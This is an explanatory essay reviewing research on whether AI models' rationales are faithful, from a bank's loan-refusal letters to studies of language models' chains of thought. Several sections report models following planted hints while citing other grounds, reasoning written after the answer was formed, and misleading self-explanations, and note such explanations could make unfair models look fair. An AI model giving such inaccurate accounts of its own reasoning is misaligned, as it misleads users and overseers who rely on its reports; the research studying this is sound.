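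A rationale can match the one a person would give even if the model used something else. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". A faithful rationale for it would list those words and score close to zero, because no person would call them evidence of atheism. A rationale that listed the post's remarks about God would score well but misstate what the classifier used.

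Jacovi and Goldberg give two more reasons to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. Wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, but the passages people mark support the right label. Nobody can recognize a faithful explanation just by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do that wouldn't need the explanation.

They don't accept a model's design as proof of faithfulness either. DeYoung and colleagues treat models that select some words and predict from those alone as faithful by construction, so they measure only whether the selected words match those people choose. This assumption is too generous, because the number of words a selector passes on can reveal its verdict, as in the beer example.

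### Two ways for a letter to be unfaithful

A rationale is incomplete if it leaves out a factor that mattered, and unsound if it cites one that didn't. The letter that A received is incomplete, because it leaves out the postcode flag. This one is unsound:

"We refused your application because of a missed payment, your level of debt, your postcode and your short time in your present job."

This letter names all three drivers, but it also cites A's job, which the model has no information about. Unlike the letter she received, it lets her challenge the use of her postcode, but it might also lead her to turn down a better job. A letter can both omit drivers and cite something that isn't one, as the letter that cited only her surname did.

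Any short account of a large model will be incomplete. Unsoundness is harder to excuse, because keeping a letter short doesn't require adding a false factor. Jacovi and Goldberg think it unproductive to ask only whether a method is faithful, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, and a critic can always find some input for which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. The bank's stock letter is accurate for B, and for anyone else at an unmarked address whose missed payments and debt led to the refusal. It is misleading when the flag is set, so the bank could work out exactly which applicants shouldn't get it.

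### Taking away what the rationale cites

If a rationale names the factors that mattered, removing them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung and colleagues turn this idea into two scores:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Here *x* is the input, *r* is the part that the rationale cites, and *x* ∖ *r* is the input without that part. *m*(·)<sub>j</sub> is the model's probability for class *j*, the class it originally predicted. A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing the cited part lowers this probability. Despite its name, the sufficiency score should be low, because the probability should fall little when the model is given only the cited part.

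For the bank's model, *j* is refusal, the score serves as the probability of refusal, and setting a factor to zero counts as removing it. A's score is 0.786. Without the missed payment and the debt, it is 0.332, so the letter's comprehensiveness is 0.454. With only those two factors, it is 0.450, so the letter's sufficiency is 0.336. The table compares this letter with others the bank could have written.

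| Factors the letter cites | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, debt (the actual letter) | 0.454 | 0.336 |
| Postcode flag | 0.336 | 0.454 |
| Missed payment, postcode flag | 0.517 | 0.261 |
| Debt, postcode flag | 0.588 | 0.163 |
| All three | 0.686 | 0 |
| All three, and time in present job | 0.686 | 0 |

The actual letter scores better on both measures than the letter that names only the flag, because it cites two factors instead of one. Yet the flag is the only factor that can reverse the decision by itself. Among the three letters that cite two factors, the actual letter comes last on both measures. The scores are therefore useful for comparing rationales of equal length, and DeYoung and colleagues control for length. When a method gives every word an importance score, they either keep as many of the top-scoring words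 as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

The last two rows are identical because removing an unused factor changes nothing. These scores therefore can't be used to detect a rationale that lists unused factors alongside the ones that affected the decision, and a rationale that cited the whole application would get a perfect score. A good score shows that the cited factors mattered jointly, but not that each of them did.

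A bad result is also ambiguous. The rationale may have missed something that influenced the decision, or the input may contain evidence for the same decision beyond what the rationale cited, as when a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "a waste of time". Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that different parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption they don't endorse.

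The edited inputs can also be unlike anything the model has seen. An applicant with no debt is ordinary, but a review with its adjectives removed is broken text, and a model may change its answer for that reason alone. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) had to replace removed words with an unknown-word marker in some models and with a row of hash signs in another, which had no such marker. The result then depends partly on how the model reacts to hash signs.

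Nobody has a list of what truly drives a large trained network's decisions, so researchers can't check these scores against one. They can get around this for one driver at a time by introducing that driver themselves.

### Planting a cue

Suppose a language model screens loan applications and gives a reason for each decision. A planted-cue test would go like this.

1. The researcher runs the model on 200 applications and records the decisions.
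2. She runs it again after adding a line that contains no information about the applicant's finances, such as "The branch manager expects this one to be refused."
3. She picks out the applications that the model approved before and refuses now.
4. She checks whether the reasons given for those refusals mention the manager.

Suppose 40 decisions changed and 10 of the stated reasons mention the manager. The other 30 are incomplete, since the added line was the only difference between the two runs. Language models often choose words partly at random, so she also has to repeat the original run to see how many decisions change without the added line. A stated reason can also fail by mentioning the manager's view but claiming it made no difference.

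Failing this test is strong evidence of unfaithfulness, and language models often fail it, but passing is much weaker evidence of faithfulness. A model that mentions a conspicuous line about the manager might still leave out the influence of the postcode, and the researcher couldn't tell, because they know only how the cue affected the result. Applications whose result didn't change are hard to interpret, since the line may have moved the model closer to refusal without changing its decision. Real applications also don't contain such lines, so the model may handle the test applications in an unusual way.

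The researcher can look for unsound reasons by including a detail in the applications that doesn't affect the model's decisions. If she varies the applicant's time in the job across many applications and the decisions never change, any reason that cites time in the job is unsound.

### Asking for the edit that changes the answer

A third test checks what a model's explanation implies about its own behaviour. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had a language model label a text, then asked it to edit the text as little as possible so that its label would change. They gave the edited text back to the model to label again. Their measure of faithfulness is the proportion of edits that work,

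$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i)\bigr],$$

where *f* is the model's labelling, *x*<sub>i</sub> an original text and *x*′<sub>i</sub> the edited one. The bracket counts 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't.

If the bank's model could produce such edits for A, "clear the postcode flag" would pass and "clear the debt" would fail. The debt still affects her score, so a failed edit shows only that the change isn't enough to alter the decision, not that the model didn't use what was edited. A successful edit is informative only if it is small. Replacing A's whole application with that of someone who has no debt, no missed payments and no flag would also get an approval, but she would learn almost nothing from it. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore also measure how close each edit stays to the original.

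This test is better than deletion in one respect, because the edited texts read like ordinary texts. But a model can pass it without any information about how it makes its own decisions. Any good writer can turn a negative film review into a positive one by changing a few words, and any competent classifier will then label it positive. To rule this out, a researcher could check whether a model's edits change its own label more often than another model's edits do.

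### Measuring both properties

Plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests, but researchers can run both on the same rationales. DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the words a classifier used: its attention weights, the gradient of its output, and LIME. In the table, agreement is 1 if a method gives every word that people marked a higher score than any word they left unmarked.

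| Dataset | Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Film reviews | Slope | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Film reviews | Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 |
| Sentence pairs | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Sentence pairs | Slope | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| Sentence pairs | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Sentence pairs | Random scores | 0.357 | 0.081 |

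On film reviews, methods that agreed more with people chose words that mattered less to the classifier (random scores aside). On the sentence pairs, the two measures ranked the methods in the same order. So high agreement doesn't reliably predict either high or low faithfulness. On a set of articles about clinical trials, attention scored 0.506 for agreement and random scores got 0.014, but removing the words that attention picked out changed the output no more than removing random ones. The classifier was poor at that task, though, so there may have been little for any method to find.

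Researchers can ask a language model which words influenced its decision. Randl and colleagues did this with three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 titles of food recalls and 200 snippets of film reviews. They had each model name the hazard or the sentiment, then quote the phrases that had influenced its answer most. They compared these phrases with the ones people had marked. They also masked a fifth of the words at a time, starting with the most important according to the explanation, then repeated the test in reverse order. If the explanation is faithful, the model's answer should change early in the first test and late in the second. The phrases often correlated well with human judgement, but they didn't fully or accurately reflect the model's decision process.

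The same group found this gap again in a larger study, *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025), with three tasks and models of up to 70 billion parameters. They suggest that the quoted phrases are the model's guess at an explanation, based on its training data. This would explain the gap, because a model trained on many film reviews can quote the phrases people treat as evidence, regardless of which phrases it relied on. Edits meant to change the answer also sometimes failed, but generating several and keeping those that passed a check solved that problem.

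Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, found that how closely the words a model quoted matched the words people chose depended on text length and task complexity. Attribution methods tended to give the highest scores to structural and formatting tokens. If those attributions are right, a faithful rationale would look very strange to a reader.

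Kalyvas and colleagues show that changing the prompt can affect faithfulness and plausibility differently. They tested ten models from two families, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and sentence pairs. They measured plausibility as the share of a model's edits that fell inside passages people had marked as evidence. Larger models did better on both properties. Doubling a model's size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the proportion of edits that changed its label, and size correlated strongly (0.78) with the share of edits inside the marked passages.

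Then they prompted the models to name the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked, but they tended to change the label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues also take the larger models' agreement with people as a sign that these models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions, an inference that Jacovi and Goldberg warn against. Larger models may just be better at identifying what people consider evidence and at rewriting reviews.

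### Whether rationales help people judge predictions

None of these tests shows whether a rationale helps someone who has to act on a prediction. Biran and McKeown tested their rationales on 33 crowd workers with no special experience of investing or machine learning. A logistic regression predicted whether each of 487 large American companies would have a higher share price ten business days later. The workers saw predictions without the companies' names and chose whether to buy or avoid each stock, with large bonuses for the two who made the most virtual money. The workers answered 1,948 questions in all.

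| Shown with the prediction | Right choices | Agreement with the classifier | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.85% | 85.22% | 2.54 |
| Chart of feature effects | 28.67% | 81.93% | 3.17 |
| Written justification | 29.1% | 83.98% | 3.21 |
| Both | 32.17% | 81.31% | 3.38 |

The written justification did about as well as the chart, and the two together did best. People with more information were more satisfied but slightly less likely to follow the classifier, so the justifications weren't simply making them agree with it.

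Every accuracy figure is below 50 per cent, which is odd for a choice between two options. The reason is that most of the stocks rose and people bought too few of them. The reported accuracy, precision (the share of purchased stocks that rose) and recall (the share of rising stocks that people bought) imply that about 79 per cent of the stocks rose, so anyone who bought every stock would have been right about 79 per cent of the time. People who saw only the prediction bought about 22 per cent of the stocks.

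The justifications seem to have done more than make people bolder in a rising market. People who saw only the prediction bought 16 per cent of the stocks that rose and 45 per cent of those that fell. With the text and the chart, they bought 27 per cent of the risers and 47 per cent of the fallers, so most of the extra purchases were of stocks that rose. But even with both aids, people did worse than they would have by picking at random. They mostly followed the classifier, which by these figures can't have been right on more than about 39 per cent of the questions shown without a justification. Biran and McKeown give its accuracy as 58.5 per cent and don't explain the difference. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a justification can improve judgement, but only weak evidence of the size of the improvement.

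Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested language models' explanations on people who couldn't easily check the answers. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each one eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Half the answers were wrong. Participants said whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

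The researchers assigned participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw R1's chain of thought, a summary of it, a separate explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
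| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

The table only partly supports Palod and colleagues' conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2 to 58.0 per cent. But chains of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, and the gap between the two was as large as with two-sided explanations. *False trust*, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest, at 47.3 per cent, among people who saw no explanation.

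The two-sided version had the lowest false trust, at 40.9 per cent, and the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. But each acceptance rate comes from about a hundred judgements, and chance could easily produce a seven-point gap between two such rates. The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

### Better judgement or only more confidence

A rationale can improve a reader's judgement only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong, and the reader can notice the difference. Biran and McKeown's text meets the first condition at least partly, because it lists features that counted against the prediction and features that usually support such a prediction but didn't this time. A weakly supported prediction therefore gets a justification that looks weak. By contrast, in the one-sided case, Palod and colleagues prompt a model to explain why the answer is correct. The model then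 argues for a wrong answer just as readily as for a right one, and a fluent argument encourages people to accept both.

The second condition depends on what the reader already knows. Participants who thought they could solve a problem with more time judged 64.0 per cent of answers correctly with the two-sided version and 47.4 per cent with no explanation. Those who said they already knew the answer did best with no explanation, at 80.0 per cent. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense because arguments for and against are most useful to someone who can weigh them and hasn't already made up their mind.

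Feeling that you understand how a model reached its answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. When participants said that a chain of thought had helped them see how the model reached its answer, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly.

This also makes studies that report only averages hard to interpret. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether to trust something, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 28.97 per cent and their confidence by 24.73 per cent. That is a good result if their confidence rose where the model was right. But if a model is nearly always right, people who believe everything it tells them will also become more accurate and confident, and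 they will still believe it when it is wrong. Palod and colleagues made half the answers in their study wrong for this reason.

A rationale can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its output is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and would make better decisions. The highlights would still misrepresent what the model used to reach its output.

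Readers can't be relied on to notice that a rationale is unfaithful. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, a model other than R1 wrote the one-sided case from only the question and the answer, so it contained no information about how R1 got there. People still rated it as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83.0 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for R1's own chain of thought. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Sharma and others, in which people who saw explanations one at a time trusted unfaithful ones as much as genuine ones. Someone can exploit this by producing misleading explanations that make an unfair model look fair.

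## Experiments on the reasons language models give for their answers

The bank could replace its formula with a language model that reads each application and writes "Refused", followed by a paragraph of reasons. With the formula, an analyst worked out what drove the score, someone else wrote the letter, and a regulator could compare the letter with the analysis. The language model produces both the decision and the rationale, one word at a time, choosing each word to fit the text so far. Its training text contained many refusals with reasons, so it can give a plausible ending to the sentence "We refused your application because" for almost any applicant.

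The model's explanation might still be accurate, because while writing it the model can draw on internal activity from processing the application, including whatever led to "Refused". But developers seldom have a record of a decision's actual causes to train explanations against, so a model can learn to write convincing explanations without learning to make them accurate. There is more reason to expect a chain of thought to be accurate, because the model writes it before the answer and computes the answer partly from it. But a chain of thought can still omit something that influenced the answer, and the model may have in effect reached the answer before writing it.

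### Hints that go unmentioned

Experiments that planted cues in prompts gave the first clear evidence that language models can leave out of their explanations something that influenced their answers. In 2023 Turpin and others added cues such as a remark that an expert favoured one option, or worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the option the cue favoured, but their chains of thought didn't mention the cue.

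Reasoning models get extra training, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. In 2025 Chen and others tested two of them on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. They also found that chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long one is no more likely to be complete. When further reinforcement learning made a model rely on hints more, its reasoning still mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

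Young then tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose developers have released the weights. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In these cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 per cent of the time, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and 89.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

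These rates depend on how acknowledgements are classified. In a companion study, Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that presented an answer as somebody's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The choice of method could therefore account for a gap of a few points between two models, but not a gap of fifty.

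Young also searched for keywords separately in the models' thinking and in the answers that followed. About 87.5 per cent of the thinking texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. The counts aren't enough to show this, because a short answer leaves out most of what a long chain of thought contains, and a text can mention the hint without saying that it mattered. Whatever the cause, an applicant would normally read only the answer and so miss any acknowledgement that appears only in the thinking.

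Most of these tests use misleading hints, which may make the reasoning look more complete than it is. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions wrong hints more often because they conflict with the rest of its reasoning. If other models behave the same way, a factor that influenced the answer is most likely to go unmentioned when the other evidence supports the same answer, as A's missed payment and debt support the same decision as her postcode.

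The problem persists in models from 2026. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on graduate-level science questions. A model might use a hint because it can't solve the question, so they gave each model 60 questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. As the hint, they placed a wrong answer in a tag next to each question. They measured how often a model gave that answer without acknowledging the tag in its reasoning, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint.

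All eleven models chose the hinted answers more often than they would have without the hints. The excess rate of following a hint without acknowledging it ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. The lowest figure amounts to about two questions in 60 and could be noise. GPT-5.5 could normally answer all of its questions, but on more than a third of them it gave the planted wrong answer and offered other grounds in its reasoning. Following hints and failing to mention them are separate tendencies. Gemini 3 Flash followed the tag most often but ranked in the middle for leaving it out.

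Researchers who tested three widely used closed models on medical questions in 2026 also found that the models readily followed hints without acknowledging them. But changing the order of the answer options had little effect. When the researchers interfered with the stated reasoning steps, they found that these steps often had no causal effect on the prediction. A doctor who checks such reasoning may therefore be checking steps that didn't affect the answer.

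### Answers that come before the reasoning

If the steps have no effect, the model must have reached its answer some other way, possibly before writing any of them. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers formed before the steps in five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. In four yes-or-no tasks, the models had to say whether a sentence contains an anachronism (someone at the battle of Iwo Jima speaks into an iPhone), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, or whether a conclusion follows from a few facts about the order of objects.

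Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At that colon, before the model had written anything, they recorded its activations, the long list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. They did this for 500 questions per task, let the model finish, and sorted the recordings by its final answer. Subtracting the average for "no" from the average for "yes" gives a direction,

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

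For 500 new questions, the researchers measured how closely the activations at the colon aligned with *w*. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model goes on to answer "yes" scores higher on this measure than a randomly chosen one it answers "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The accuracies in the table are averages over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
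|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Social judgement | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Sport | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688 to 0.878 |

On the first two tasks, the final answer can be read almost perfectly before the reasoning starts, and the reasoning hardly improves accuracy. On logical deduction, the answer is much harder to read beforehand, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models compute it as they write.

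This is plausible, but the figures fit it only loosely. Reasoning raised accuracy on sport almost as much as on logic, though the answers on sport were usually readable in advance. On the logic task, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and also had the most readable answers (0.878). Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least readable answers (0.688).

The researchers also replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer straight away. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than a fifth of the answers changed. They then substituted reasoning edited to imply the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where reasoning added least, this changed between 52 and 78 per cent of answers. So a model can usually reach the same answer without the reasoning, but it will often change that answer if the reasoning implies a different one.

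To find out whether *w* affects the answer, they added a multiple of it to the activations at every step after the prompt:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w.$$

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α pushes it towards "no". Any large enough push will disrupt a model, and a model that answers at random changes its answer about half the time. The researchers therefore compared pushes along *w* with equally large pushes in random directions perpendicular to *w*. Pushes along *w* often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than the random pushes, especially in the larger models.

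When the models' answers were reversed, the reasoning they wrote usually had false premises, a conclusion that didn't follow, or both. Pushed towards "yes" on a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, one model supported that answer by writing that he is a basketball player. In another case, a model correctly wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they are the cheapest. A second language model classified a random sample of 200 such texts. In 47 the only fault was invented premises, and in 40 it was a conclusion that didn't follow. More than half, 108, had both faults, so neither example is typical. On a second pass, that model gave the same label 81.5 per cent of the time.

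Two simpler explanations could together account for these texts. The first is that the push changed the reasoning, which then led to a new answer. Cox and colleagues reply that this can't explain cases like the limes, where the reasoning still supports the old answer. The second is that the push acted directly on the words of the final answer, since it continued while the model wrote them. They reply that this can't explain the false claim that Messi is a basketball player, which comes earlier in the text. Both replies are right, but the first explanation could still account for Messi and the second for the limes. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the push just before the answer, which would help to separate the two explanations.

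The effect also seems weaker in models trained to reason. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the early activations predicted the answer with an AUC above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and pushing along *w* changed answers hardly more than a random push did. Cox and colleagues think more of the decision in such models may happen during the written reasoning. That would help anyone who relies on the text, but the evidence comes from one model and one way of pushing.

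Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained a program to predict from the activations of three small open models whether a planted hint would change the model's answer. They used only cases in which the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The program's predictions before the model had written anything were about as accurate as GPT-5 nano's predictions from the complete reasoning. Its predictions after the reasoning were more accurate than GPT-5 nano's, though GPT-5 nano is a small model and so a modest standard.

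They also found that information can be readable from a model's activations without affecting its answer. In two of the three models, another program could identify the option the hint favoured from the final activations with at least 86 per cent accuracy, even when the model had not followed the hint. Cox and colleagues' AUC figures need the same caution, because they show that the answer is available early, but the model might still compute it again while reasoning.

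### Explanations that help predict behaviour

These experiments suggest that a language model's reasons are often incomplete or written to fit an answer, but they don't show that the reasons are uninformative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They also wanted a test that doesn't rely on fooling the model, because they expect better models to stop following planted hints.

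The test uses two models. The *reference model* answers a question and explains its answer. The *predictor* sees the question and the answer, and has to guess how the reference model will answer a similar question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers compute the *normalized simulatability gain*,

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}},$$

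where the two accuracies are the shares of correct guesses with and without the explanation. If a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30. The explanations have removed 30 per cent of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean that they made prediction perfect, and a negative gain that they made it worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five models serving as predictors. Six thousand pairs used records about patients, employees and bank customers, for questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave soon. Both records in each pair were real, and they differed in at most two features. Using real records avoided absurd edits such as a woman in her thirties who went through the menopause after 40, which an older method had produced.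 The other thousand pairs were dilemmas about self-driving cars.

Every reference model's explanations helped predictors on average. The gain ranged from 11.0 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Explanations could help even when the model often answered wrongly. Gemma 3 27B's explanations produced a gain of 34.9 per cent, although it answered only 49.5 per cent of questions correctly, averaged over the six datasets that have correct answers. Explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the chains of thought did. The chains of thought were over five times as long, which may have made the useful part harder to find.

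These improvements are modest, between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points, because they were already right in 78 or 79 per cent of cases without the explanation. Part of the benefit comes from predicting fewer changes that don't happen. When the reference model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors wrongly expected a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time without the explanation and 12 to 20 per cent of the time with it.

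Almost any sensible explanation might have done that, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer.

| Family of the model being predicted | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
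| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

One pair of questions shows where the difference comes from. In the first, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time with the company, while Sonnet's stressed her low salary in an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. The employee in the second question had more education and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's second answer correctly when given that model's own explanation, and wrongly when given the other model's.

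Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. The advantage appears in all five families and is too consistent to be chance, but it is small. An explanation written by an outsider without access to the model provides roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The advantage also doesn't prove that models can observe their own processing. A model that gives a lot of weight to an employee's time in the job may also tend to mention it when asked for reasons, because the same training shaped both tendencies. Its explanations would then be more predictive than an outsider's without any self-observation.

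### Principles that don't survive a swap

Averages also don't show how often explanations mislead. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. Among the ten models for which they give figures, the rate ran from 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B. The label is a little too strong, because the definition doesn't require that any predictor would have guessed correctly without the explanation, and some of these cases may just be hard to predict.

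In one example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women with matching occupations who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Claude's explanation cited a principle against actively causing harm, and GPT-5.2's was that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing, both models chose to swerve, which is hard to reconcile with the reasons they had given.

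Neither principle mentions gender, so neither can explain the reversal. In both versions, each model chose the option that killed the men. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part. Mayne and colleagues ran two other models repeatedly to measure the effect of randomness. Even someone who always guessed the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations achieved about 35 per cent, so randomness does not account for most of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

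The dilemmas had the lowest gain of any dataset, at 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for predicting diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions on the dilemmas substantially worse, with a gain of −30.4 per cent. The pattern differed for predictions of income, where changes to a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes to race, sex or age made almost no difference. There were exceptions. For example, one explanation by Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same fault as the bank's letter to A, as it mentioned neither race nor marital status, although the model's prediction changed when these details did.

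### Different reasons for the same decision

A person's identity can also affect the rationale when it can't have affected the decision. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in the person's demographic group, usually signalled by a name. Across the 400 resulting pairs, the two explanations differed in length by 29.9 words on average. The gap was largest for Qwen3 32B, at 74 words. The model sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other.

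Veldanda reports differences on all eight measures, with extremely small p-values. But the test checks whether the size of the difference is above zero, regardless of which group got more. Two texts written for two names will almost always differ in length by at least a word, so the test could hardly have failed to find a difference. Veldanda doesn't report comparisons between names from the same group, which would have shown how much variation any change of name causes.

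The comparisons that show which group received longer explanations or more reasons are more informative. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, though this result comes from only eight scenarios. Explanations for white people and racial minorities differed in length by 2.2 words, which isn't distinguishable from zero. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equal detail, didn't significantly reduce the differences in length.

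The study therefore gives limited evidence of unequal treatment and none about what causes decisions. It does show that a rationale is an output with its own causes. If the bank's new system wrote a three-sentence rationale for A and a three-paragraph one for B, the difference might come from their names, even if the names had no effect on either refusal.

### Whether these tests suit self-explanations

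In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models' explanations of their own answers. They share the worry that edited inputs can confuse a model, and add that language models are unstable even without heavy editing. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma or asking for an explanation can change the answer. A model may also keep labelling a review as positive after someone has deleted every word of praise.

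These are good reasons to distrust a single run or a heavily edited text, but they count less against experiments with planted hints. If answers changed only because a sentence was added, they would scatter over the other options, but in these experiments they move towards the option in the hint. Dhoot and colleagues also subtract the rate at which a model picks that option anyway, which addresses much of the remaining concern. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length would be an even better control.

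Mayne and colleagues' test also avoids the worst of these problems, because it uses complete, realistic records and deletes nothing. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the experiment but exclude simulatability from their discussion, explaining in a footnote that it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. The experiment deserved more attention, because it is the strongest available evidence that self-explanations contain useful information.

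They acknowledge that the objection about deleted words partly works against them. If an explanation says a model based its verdict on the word "delightful", and the verdict stays the same without that word, the explanation looks wrong. A model that falls back on what it learned in training has still used something other than the reason it cited. The exception is when a backup reason takes over once the cited one is removed, as C's postcode does for her debt.

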